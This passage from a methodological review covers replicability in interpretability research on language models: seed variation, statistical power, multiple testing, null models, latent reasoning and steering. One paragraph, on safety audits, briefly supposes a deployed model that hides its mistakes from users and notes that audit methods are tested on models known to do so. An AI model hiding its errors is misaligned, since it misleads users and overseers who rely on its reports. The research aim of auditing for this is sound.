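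Trott also considers the objection that most models have no alternative seeds or saved checkpoints, which would make generalization too hard to study. Trott replies that the problem is even worse, because the released models are themselves unrepresentative, but that a difficult question can still matter. Researchers can use the suites that do exist, and a study of where heads are located does not need checkpoints from throughout training. This is a good answer for small models, but it provides no way to study the question in large ones, even though it establishes that the question is important.

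### Suites with several training seeds

A few groups have trained the same model repeatedly and released the results.

| Suite | Training runs | Parameters | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2022) | 25 | About 110 million | 28 intermediate ones for five runs |
| GPT-2 runs (2021) | 5 at each of 2 sizes | 124 and 355 million | About 600 per run |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 14 to 410 million | 154 per run |
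| Parc (2025) | 6 for each of 3 architectures | 130 to 169 million | 73 per run |

MultiBERTs are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT fills in missing words and does not write text from left to right. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, and the scores followed similar paths in different runs. The models' answers to science questions were less consistent, with a Cohen's kappa between seeds of about 0.5 out of a possible 1.

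Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and unusually low accuracy. If a fifth of all such runs went wrong, a study of three seeds would miss the problem about half the time. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier, so a study of only those models would have missed it too. However, the probe scores developed so similarly across sizes that van der Wal and colleagues consider small models a good guide to larger ones. Nobody can yet check this with public seeds at the scale of current reasoning models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the group that trained them had not released them.

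In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained the Parc models, which include two architectures that are not transformers. From step 80 of training, the probabilities these models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93 across seeds and architectures. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, however, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared PolyPythias seeds using KL divergence and found that the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. The two results are compatible because two models' probabilities can correlate almost perfectly even if one model is much more confident than the other.

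Unlike those two studies, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the models. The team used about 1,200 of its own small transformers, covering 26 designs, and matched each attention head in one run to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated heads have a positive similarity, and 0.70 may be weak agreement. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so claims about heads in 500-token generations may hold poorly across runs.

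Hidden states were more consistent across runs than heads, but Bali and colleagues measured the two differently, so the size of the gap means little. The hidden-state measure also ignores rotation, so two runs can score as consistent when their hidden states have the same arrangement along different directions. A "reflection" direction from one run may therefore be meaningless in another, even if both represent reflection. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made heads more consistent in the deeper designs with almost no change in performance. Stability across seeds therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and researchers cannot assume that stability under one recipe will hold under another.

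In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for what stays the same across seeds, since an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change. This is sensible, but a description can become so abstract that it fits any network, so it is useful to check whether the description also fits an untrained model.

### Designing a comparison across models

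Researchers should vary seed, size, family and post-training separately. If a large Llama reasoning model has four states and a small Pythia base model has six, the difference could come from size, family or post-training. Testing the effect of seed requires several training runs of one recipe, and testing the effect of size requires models from one family with the same training data. Comparing families requires separately pretrained models of similar size. For post-training, it is best to compare each fine-tuned model with its own base. A sign test on these comparisons needs at least six pairs, preferably from six different families.

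The model is the unit of analysis for a claim about models. Researchers first estimate the effect and its uncertainty within each model, using as many prompts as that requires, and then analyse the estimates across models. Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds are separate data points for a claim about that recipe, but together they count as one data point for a claim about model families.

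Researchers should also publish every model's result, because an average can depend on one unusual model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for shared patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. A weaker pattern remained after correcting for this preference, but it was only marginally significant and came from two pairs of near-duplicate models and, again, Llama-3.2-1B.

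*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) is a good template for reporting. It sorts effects into three groups: those that had a similar size in every seed, those that had only the same direction, and those that did not replicate. For the second group, the paper makes claims only about direction.

### When one model is enough

A claim that something is possible needs only one example. If researchers show convincingly that one language model plans a rhyme before writing the line, then language models can do so, even if a hundred others don't. One model can also refute a universal claim. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small networks that track nested brackets with specialized attention in layer 1. A network trained from one additional seed reached comparable accuracy with specialized attention in layer 0, so this training does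 not always produce the same circuit.

A safety audit of a deployed model is also about one set of weights. If a company wants to know whether its model hides mistakes from users, models trained with other seeds are irrelevant, and the effort should go into prompts and generations that resemble real use. The company has to repeat the audit if it fine-tunes or replaces the model. The claim that the audit method can be trusted is general, however, and testing it takes many models, including some that are known to hide their mistakes.

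## Why findings from small studies fail to replicate

A pattern found in one model may be missing from another because the models differ. When a second team studies the same model with the same kind of prompts and still fails to replicate a finding, small samples are a common reason. They exaggerate real effects and make them harder to tell from chance patterns.

### Why significant results from small samples are too large

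Suppose an intervention raises the rate of a behaviour from 50% to 60%, and researchers sample 20 generations with it and 20 without. The standard error of the difference is √((0.25 + 0.24)/20), or 15.7 percentage points. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 31 points, which is three times the true difference. The chance of this, called the study's power, is about 10%.

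| Generations per condition | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average size of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 31 points | 38 points |
| 100 | 30% | 14 points | 18 points |
| 390 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 99% | 4 points | 10 points |

With 20 generations per condition, about one significant result in 20 also has the wrong sign.

The errors in small studies would average out if researchers published every study, but they publish, or notice, mainly the significant ones, which tend to overestimate the effect. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* warns against treating significance in a small study as especially impressive, as if the effect had been strong enough to overcome the noise. Often the noise itself pushed the result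 over the significance threshold.

Low power also means that a larger share of significant results are entirely false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. At a 5% significance threshold, the 900 false ideas produce about 45 significant results. The true ideas produce 80 with 80% power but only ten with 10% power, so at 10% power more than four in five significant results are false. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* cites an estimate that the median power of neuroimaging studies was 8%.

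### Replication rates in psychology and economics

P-values just under 0.05 are a warning sign of low power. In the study with 20 generations per condition, 72% of significant results would have a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 26% in a study with 80% power.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled 103 findings from four large replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest did so 28% of the time. The overall rate was 49%, which implies roughly 48 findings in the first group and 55 in the second. Each group's percentage therefore has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

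Some failures are expected even if the original estimate was exactly right. If the original p-value was 0.05, an identical study has a 50% chance of reaching significance again, and if it was 0.005, the chance is 80%. But these replications were usually larger than the originals, with about 90% power or more to detect the original effect. A replication rate of 28% therefore suggests that many of the original effects were exaggerated or did not exist.

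*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline. The project tested 274 positive claims and replicated 151 of them. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

### Brain imaging, and where the comparison fails

Neuroscientists, like interpretability researchers, often record thousands of numbers from a few independent units. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) used scans from about 50,000 people to measure how features of the brain correlate with traits such as cognitive ability. The largest correlation that replicated in new data was 0.16. With 25 people, about the median for imaging studies, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation extends 0.52 either way, so two studies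 can reach opposite conclusions by chance. Replication rates were around 5% for samples below 500 and 25% for samples of 1,964.

*Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* reports that the strongest correlation between brain connectivity and fluid intelligence was 0.21 in a dataset of 900 people, 0.12 in one of 3,928 and 0.07 in one of 32,725. The datasets cover different age groups, but Marek and colleagues found similar correlations in all three when they cut the datasets to the same size.

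Ebadi, Kaderi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, drew repeated subsamples from recordings of electrical brain activity in 2,874 young people. With 30 people per group, a typical size, average power was about 10%. Depending on the subsample, alpha activity seemed higher, lower or about the same in autistic participants compared with controls. At that size, 98.6% of significant features appeared to explain more than five times as much variance as in the full dataset. Because variance explained is a squared quantity, a fivefold exaggeration corresponds to just over a doubling of the difference between groups.

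These sample sizes do not transfer directly to language models. Marek and colleagues studied differences between people and note that lesions, interventions and comparisons within one person have larger effects. Removing a direction from a model's hidden states is more like a lesion. The effect of Nadaf's intervention, which eliminated misaligned generations, would be obvious with a few dozen prompts. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) also argue, in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, that methods combining many brain regions into one prediction need fewer people. A probe combines the dimensions of a hidden state in a similar way.

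The biggest difference between brain-scanning studies and studies of language model generations is cost. Brain scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, while generating text is cheap enough to repeat an entire experiment many times. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that most AI research has no shortage of participants. Extra training runs and independently trained models are still expensive, but there is rarely a good reason to use only 20 generations per condition.

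Researchers who get a p-value of 0.03 can usually repeat the experiment with a larger sample. They should analyse the new data separately, because adding generations to the original sample and retesting until the result is significant raises the false-alarm rate. Testing at five evenly spaced points raises it from 5% to 14%.

### Testing 640 components

Because each test takes little effort, researchers can also easily run many. Suppose they check 20 components in each of 32 layers for a difference between two conditions. That makes 640 tests, and if there are no real differences, about 32 will still be significant at the 5% level.

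The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 640 tests a p-value has to be below 0.000078. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false-discovery rate, the average share of accepted results that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/640, and accepts the *k* smallest. If the tests are independent, the false-discovery rate is at most 5%.

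The table shows what to expect if 40 of the 640 components really differ, each by 3.5 standard errors.

| Method | Real differences found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38 | 30 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 27 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 13 | Almost none |

Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for finding candidates to test again, and Bonferroni for claims about a particular component. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. A permutation test avoids this. The researchers shuffle the condition labels among the generations, rerun all 640 tests, and record the largest difference, measured in standard errors. After many shuffles, they accept the components whose real differences exceed 95% of those maxima.

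None of these methods makes up for a small sample. With 20 generations per condition, an observed difference must be about 62 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, six times the true difference of ten. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* describes the same problem in brain imaging, where stricter correction reduces false alarms but exaggerates the effects that pass. Reaching 80% power under Bonferroni would take about 1,120 generations per condition instead of 390.

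### Tests that nobody counted

Researchers can correct for multiple testing only if they count every analysis they tried. Suppose they can cluster any of 32 layers into two to eight groups and use any of three thresholds to decide whether a generation has entered a state. They then have 672 possible analyses. If they try several and publish only the clearest, an uncorrected p-value doesn't account for the others. Ten independent analyses of pure noise have a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 0.05 level. Researchers can select results this way without meaning to, for example by choosing a layer because its plot looks cleaner.

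Analysis choices can greatly affect a study's conclusions. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions*, Sarkar (2026) audited the study's own ranking of eight language models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. Some prompts had been through several rounds of measurement, and two reasonable rules for merging the rounds gave different scores for four of the eight models. Switching between an absolute and a relative tolerance changed the number of stable cases from 50 to 80 out of 98. Of the seven claims and assumptions that Sarkar examined, only the identity of the least consistent model held up firmly. For circuits, Mahale likewise found that analysis choices mattered far more than the sample of prompts.

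### Models, settings and judges that change

Ten weeks later, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models in Sarkar's ranking. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers that used language models, of which only 29 reported the temperature. The team tried to repeat the 18 studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to have usable code and data, but could run only five and fully reproduced none. One of the five had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python, but in 15 new runs the rate never exceeded 56%. The original study did not record which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can check whether a change of model explains the lower rate.

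Researchers who record hidden states mostly use open-weight models, whose weights they can save. But they often use a hosted model to write prompts, label sentences or judge outputs, and a change in that model can change the result. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lists each model's exact provider name and query dates, along with the models used for grading. It treats its saved measurements as the reference for its results because hosted models change.

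Identical requests can produce different text even with greedy decoding, because computers round intermediate results and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests are running at the same time. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Researchers can largely avoid this by publishing the generated tokens, so that others can run the same text through the model and record nearly the same hidden states.

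Limits on time or length can also distort a sample. Sarkar's software timed out any request after 60 seconds, which may be why reasoning models from two developers had seemed unavailable. In a later test, eight of 11 models failed to produce a valid answer within 1,500 tokens but succeeded with a limit of 8,000. Researchers who discard unfinished generations may remove the longest reasoning, so they should report how many they discarded.

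Hand-picked transcripts are a more familiar problem. If a model does something striking in 2% of generations, a researcher who reads 150 has a 95% chance of finding at least one example. To judge how common the behaviour is, readers need to know how many transcripts the researcher read and how they chose the one they published. Ideally, readers would also see a random sample of the others.

### Attempts to reproduce interpretability findings

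In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Features for possible rhyming words were active at the line break before the model wrote the line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for another word changed the line's ending, but only when done at the line break. That result came from a single poem. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a word at the planning stage made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

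*Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the finding on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using features from cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders. An early version of the experiment seemed to show that the intervention disrupted Llama's natural rhymes, but it used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a rate near zero from anything below 40%. Jacopin then registered the criteria and sampled 8,640 lines, and the disruption no longer passed the corrected threshold.

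In the larger experiment, intervening at the line break strongly affected the next word. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines with the intervention and none without it. But only 38 lines ended in the injected rhyme with the intervention, compared with 21 without it. After Jacopin excluded lines that ended with the injected word itself, the counts were 23 and 17, which is no clear difference. Jacopin had not registered this recount and labels it exploratory.

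Poorly chosen features could explain the failure, so Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that required a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement (*p* = 0.12).

This result is good evidence that an effect near the original size does not appear in these small models on these prompts. It is less precise than the count of 8,640 lines suggests, because each model had at most four prompts and the replacement test used seven pairs of poems. It also provides little evidence about larger models. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation, and cites a 2026 study in which Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that planning emerges with scale.

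The comparison was harder because Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered the model, and the best strength in Jacopin's experiments ranged from 1 to 25. In one case, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme group changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even after the larger increase, the probability was only 0.9%, so the ratio alone would be misleading.

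*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes attempts to rerun interpretability research done by AI agents. Many attempts failed because of missing packages or incompatible software. In one case, the reruns found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but its quality score was 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. All three reruns showed this discrepancy, so an unrecorded difference in the evaluation is a more likely cause than chance.

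Rerunning a paper's code checks whether the reported numbers are right, but not whether the finding depends on one particular experimental design. *Mechanist* (2026) tests AI systems on a stricter kind of replication, in which they receive a claim from each of 16 interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and have to design their own experiments.

### How to run a replication

1. Fix the analysis on pilot data. Researchers choose the layer, the independent unit, the thresholds and the rules for excluding data, and they save any fitted probe or clusters. They also decide what result would count as a failure.
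2. Choose a sample size for an effect smaller than the pilot's, for example half as large.
3. Register the plan and code by posting a dated public copy before collecting new data.
4. Collect new prompts and generations. Researchers record the model version, sampling settings, seeds, dates and judge, and save every output.
5. Publish all the outcomes, including failures and any changes to the plan.

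One of the projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled chose its sample sizes in two stages. It first collected enough data for 90% power to detect 75% of the original effect. If the first test failed to replicate the effect, it collected more data, until it had 90% power to detect 50% of the original effect. A plan with two tests needs a slightly stricter significance threshold for each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

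If the pilot was very small, even half its effect may be larger than the true effect, so it is safer to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose the study with 20 generations per condition found a difference of 35 points. A replication designed to detect 17.5 points would need about 120 generations per condition, but it would have only about 35% power if the true difference were 10 points.

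The plan also needs to define a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size are often not enough to tell whether a finding replicated. Researchers should therefore report the estimated effect and its interval, and say which effect sizes the new data rule out.

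### Replicating the ten-generation study

The researchers can use the original ten generations as the pilot. They would save the centres of the four clusters and assign each new hidden state to the nearest one. They need a prediction that the new data could contradict, because k-means would find four clusters in any data.

In the earlier example, six of the ten generations ended in the same state. The researchers could predict that more than half of new generations will end there. The pilot's share is ten points above half, so they might plan for half that margin, a true share of 55%. For 80% power, they would need about 780 generations, each from a new prompt. Generating those 390,000 tokens would probably take less effort than writing 780 different prompts. If 52% of the new generations ended in that state, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 56%. This would rule out the pilot's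 60% but leave open whether the true share is above half.

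## What more data cannot settle

Repeating the ten-generation study with 780 generations would show fairly precisely how often a generation ends in a particular cluster, but not what the cluster is. The cluster could be a stage of the model's reasoning, a topic that many of the prompts share, or a slice that k-means cut out of a continuous path. All three descriptions could still fit the data after a million more generations.

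### A dead salmon and a random network

A well-known warning about such findings comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They compared the signal in each voxel (a small block of the image) during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, they found a cluster of "active" voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold if the data were pure noise. After the team corrected for multiple tests, no active voxels remained.

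*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar exercise with the language model BERT. The researchers gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence and tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some did at *p* < 0.05. A probe trained on the same averages also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

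These two findings have different causes. The correlations come from running many tests, as in the salmon study, and correcting for that would probably remove them. The probe's success is real, because even a random network gives each word its own vector. The average vector for a sentence therefore depends on which words it contains, and words like "terrible" are more common in negative reviews. The probe's success doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

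More data would make this mistake look more convincing. If the probe were right 60% of the time, its accuracy would be 3.5 standard errors above chance with 300 test sentences and 20 with 10,000.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four kinds.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What a larger sample does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the inputs, seeds or settings, or researchers do not correct for multiple tests | Reduces the variation from whatever they sample more of |
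| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Measures the bad fit more precisely |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Nothing |
| Mismatch | The study measures one thing and claims another | Measures the wrong thing more precisely |

A larger sample helps only with the first failure, and only partly. More generations do not reduce variation between training seeds or analysis settings, or lower the rate of false positives from uncorrected tests.

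Researchers can detect misspecification by reporting how much their best explanation leaves unexplained. For example, the four-regime system of Carson and Reisizadeh left about a third of the variance in the next hidden state unexplained. Some of that variance may be randomness that no explanation could predict.

### Two mechanisms with the same output

Non-identifiability is easy to see in the same paper's example, a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals X.

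A researcher looks for the circuit by switching components off (setting them to 0). The output still equals X with B off, so A alone seems to be the circuit, but it also equals X with A off, so B alone seems to be the circuit too. The table shows the output each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
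| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns cover every possible input, so more data cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. The last two columns do distinguish them, but they require a different experiment, in which the researcher sets a component to a value it would not otherwise have had.

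Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

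This task has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves unusual room for rival explanations. When the networks had to learn several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But larger models can have rival explanations too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect alternatives. A large model has so many subsets of connections that some subsets with little overlap will add up to nearly the same output. The paper proves that such circuits exist, but this doesn't show how often a search would find them.

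The network with A and B is overdetermined, because it contains two pathways that are each sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this from underspecification, where the data fit several explanations even if the network contains only one mechanism. If every hard question in a dataset is long, a probe for difficulty and a probe for length will learn the same labels. Another million questions of the same kind would not separate them, but a few dozen short, hard ones might.

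Underspecification mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by allowing only simple explanations. Overdetermination mainly affects circuit searches and other methods that remove components, and researchers need more varied interventions to reduce it.

### What each null model rules out

A null model is built without the claimed structure, so a finding that is just as strong in the null model needs another explanation. Examples include the untrained networks in which Heap and colleagues found interpretable features and the one-regime simulations in the recovery test.

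| Null model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture, the text and the analysis produce the pattern without any training |
| Random layers on top of trained word vectors | The word vectors already contain the pattern |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The pattern appears before the model acquires the ability that it is supposed to explain |
| Shuffled labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit any labels |
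| Shuffled sentence order | The same sentences produce the pattern in any order |
| Surrogate text with the same length and token frequencies | Length and common words produce the pattern, whatever the text means |

Researchers have to choose a null model that fits the claim. Shuffling the saved hidden states would be useless for the ten-generation study, because k-means ignores their order and would return the same four clusters. A model with random weights would be a better comparison. The researchers fixed the number of clusters at four, so that number can't differ between the two models, but they could compare how well each model's clusters match human labels for the text.

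The null model should also resemble the real data in every respect except the structure being tested. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested whether probes could recognize categories of words in Pythia-160M. It compared each category with random sets of tokens of similar frequency, length and capitalization, so a probe could not succeed just by recognizing common or capitalized words. Shuffling a sequence token by token would destroy its smoothness. One control in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) is instead a circular shift, which moves the end of the sequence to the beginning. This keeps the sequence's slow drift but breaks its alignment with the brain recording.

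Comparing results against surrogate text can change a study's conclusion. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) examined how worked examples in a prompt shift a model's hidden states. One hypothesis was that a larger shift distorts the hidden states and hurts performance. But any longer prompt shifts them, so the study used random text of the same length to isolate the effect of the examples' content. This surrogate took just one extra run of the model per example. On one benchmark, models with a larger content effect benefited more from the examples (a correlation of 0.65, *p* = 0.043), which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted but only weak evidence that the shift helps.

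Comparing a trained network with randomly weighted ones can show that training added something, but not what it added, because trained and random networks differ in many ways. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares models' hidden states with recordings from human brains, calls its random networks "a matched reference, not a permutation null". A permutation test shuffles the labels to test whether they matter, which works because a shuffled set would be as likely as the real one if the labels were meaningless.

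### A test against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* randomized ones. If *k* of the randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

With *B* = 100 random networks, the trained network has to beat at least 96 of them to reach the 5% level. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0099 with *B* = 100 and 0.048 with *B* = 20. *Learning to Read Out* used 20 random draws for each control, so a category had to beat all 20 to be significant at the 5% level.

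The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe. The first predicted sentiment from 1,000 film-review sentences. It beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but was not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks at any layer. The second predicted parts of speech, and it beat probes on the random networks only at BERT's middle layers.

The third tested the claim that language models represent geography by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks, but the improvement in R² itself was slight.

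The sentiment result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Averaging over a sentence lets a probe rely on which words are present, which is often enough to classify a review. A task that cannot be solved from individual words would better test what the trained layers add.

### Patterns in silent reasoning

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) combined matched controls with interventions to study latent reasoning models. Before answering, such a model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input for several steps, called latent thoughts, instead of writing out its reasoning.

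Earlier researchers had reported two patterns in these thoughts. In models trained by a method called Coconut, the thoughts seemed to represent several routes through a graph at once and gradually narrow to the right one, like a breadth-first search. In models trained by another method, CODI, researchers could decode intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the thoughts, as if the models were using them as a scratchpad.

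Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut, CODI and several controls. One control, pause-as-thought, followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned tokens instead of feeding hidden states back in, and it showed the same search pattern as Coconut. A second control kept the feedback but mixed up the training schedule. Its search pattern ran backwards, but it solved 96% of the graph problems. In arithmetic, intermediate results could be decoded more often from pause-as-thought than from CODI.

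The team then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Training method | Graph problems | Graph problems, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

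The search pattern therefore appeared on a task where Coconut did not need its thoughts. The control shows that the pattern does not require feedback, but alone it would have been weaker evidence, because the pause-as-thought model might also search using its own thought tokens.

When Llama-3.2-1B replaced GPT-2, pause-as-thought again reproduced the search pattern, and removing the thoughts again had almost no effect on graph problems. But CODI's scratchpad pattern no longer alternated regularly, and removing the thoughts from the mixed-schedule model slightly lowered its arithmetic accuracy instead of raising it. The team released one trained model for each combination of method, task and base model, so random seeds may explain some of the differences between methods.

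### Where interventions mislead

A component can look useless when it is removed if another component takes over. In the network with A and B, removing A changes nothing, although A is sufficient by itself. Coconut's thoughts could likewise contribute to the answer when present, even if the model can reach it without them. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran the model on a different prompt and inserted the thoughts from the original run. On graph problems, this did nothing to restore the original answer. But greatly amplifying the most influential directions within the thoughts changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree.

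Edits can also create hidden states that the model would never produce. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a model to play chess with four latent thoughts and measured how often its moves were legal in 100 positions. The rate was 58% with the real thoughts, 58% with one fixed average vector in their place, 60% with random noise of the same size and 57% with the thoughts removed. It fell to 9% with vectors of zeros. The zeros probably disrupted the model because it had never encountered such an input, but someone who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model relies heavily on its thoughts.

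Kshirsagar repeated the tests with 1,000 positions. The larger sample showed that removing the thoughts slightly hurt performance. It also contained five false claims of checkmate, compared with none in the first 100 positions. But no number of positions would have shown that using zeros was the wrong edit.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular ways of editing hidden states and found that all of them produced states measurably different from natural ones. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found an extreme case of this divergence. They added steering vectors to make Qwen put verbs in the past tense and Llama translate words into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between hidden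 states when the prompt demonstrated the task correctly and when it did not. Vectors of that typical length had almost no effect. Steering produced the right answers without recreating the hidden state that the model normally has at that layer. The team had chosen settings where steering worked well and tested each on 64 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how common such extreme cases are.

Shih and colleagues also report a more convincing edit. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves with known rules, then changed the model's internal record of the current state and checked whether it applied the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer.

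Averages can hide effects in opposite directions. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note from 2024, describes a feature that seemed important for a naming task but was involved only when the names appeared in one of their two possible orders. It also describes a steering vector that worked on average but pushed a substantial share of inputs the wrong way.

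*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering worked on average, but for about a third of the questions it made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from one sample to the next, while those computed from 200 to 500 were almost identical. More examples therefore gave a more precise estimate of the average direction, but a precisely estimated direction could still be wrong for many inputs.

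Steering was more reliable when the individual examples pointed in similar directions. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that vectors for more steerable behaviours also stabilize with fewer examples. *IDEEA* (2026) adapts the steering direction to each input to try to avoid the problem. Researchers who use a single direction should report the average shift and the share of inputs that moved each way.

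### The true mechanism or a useful one

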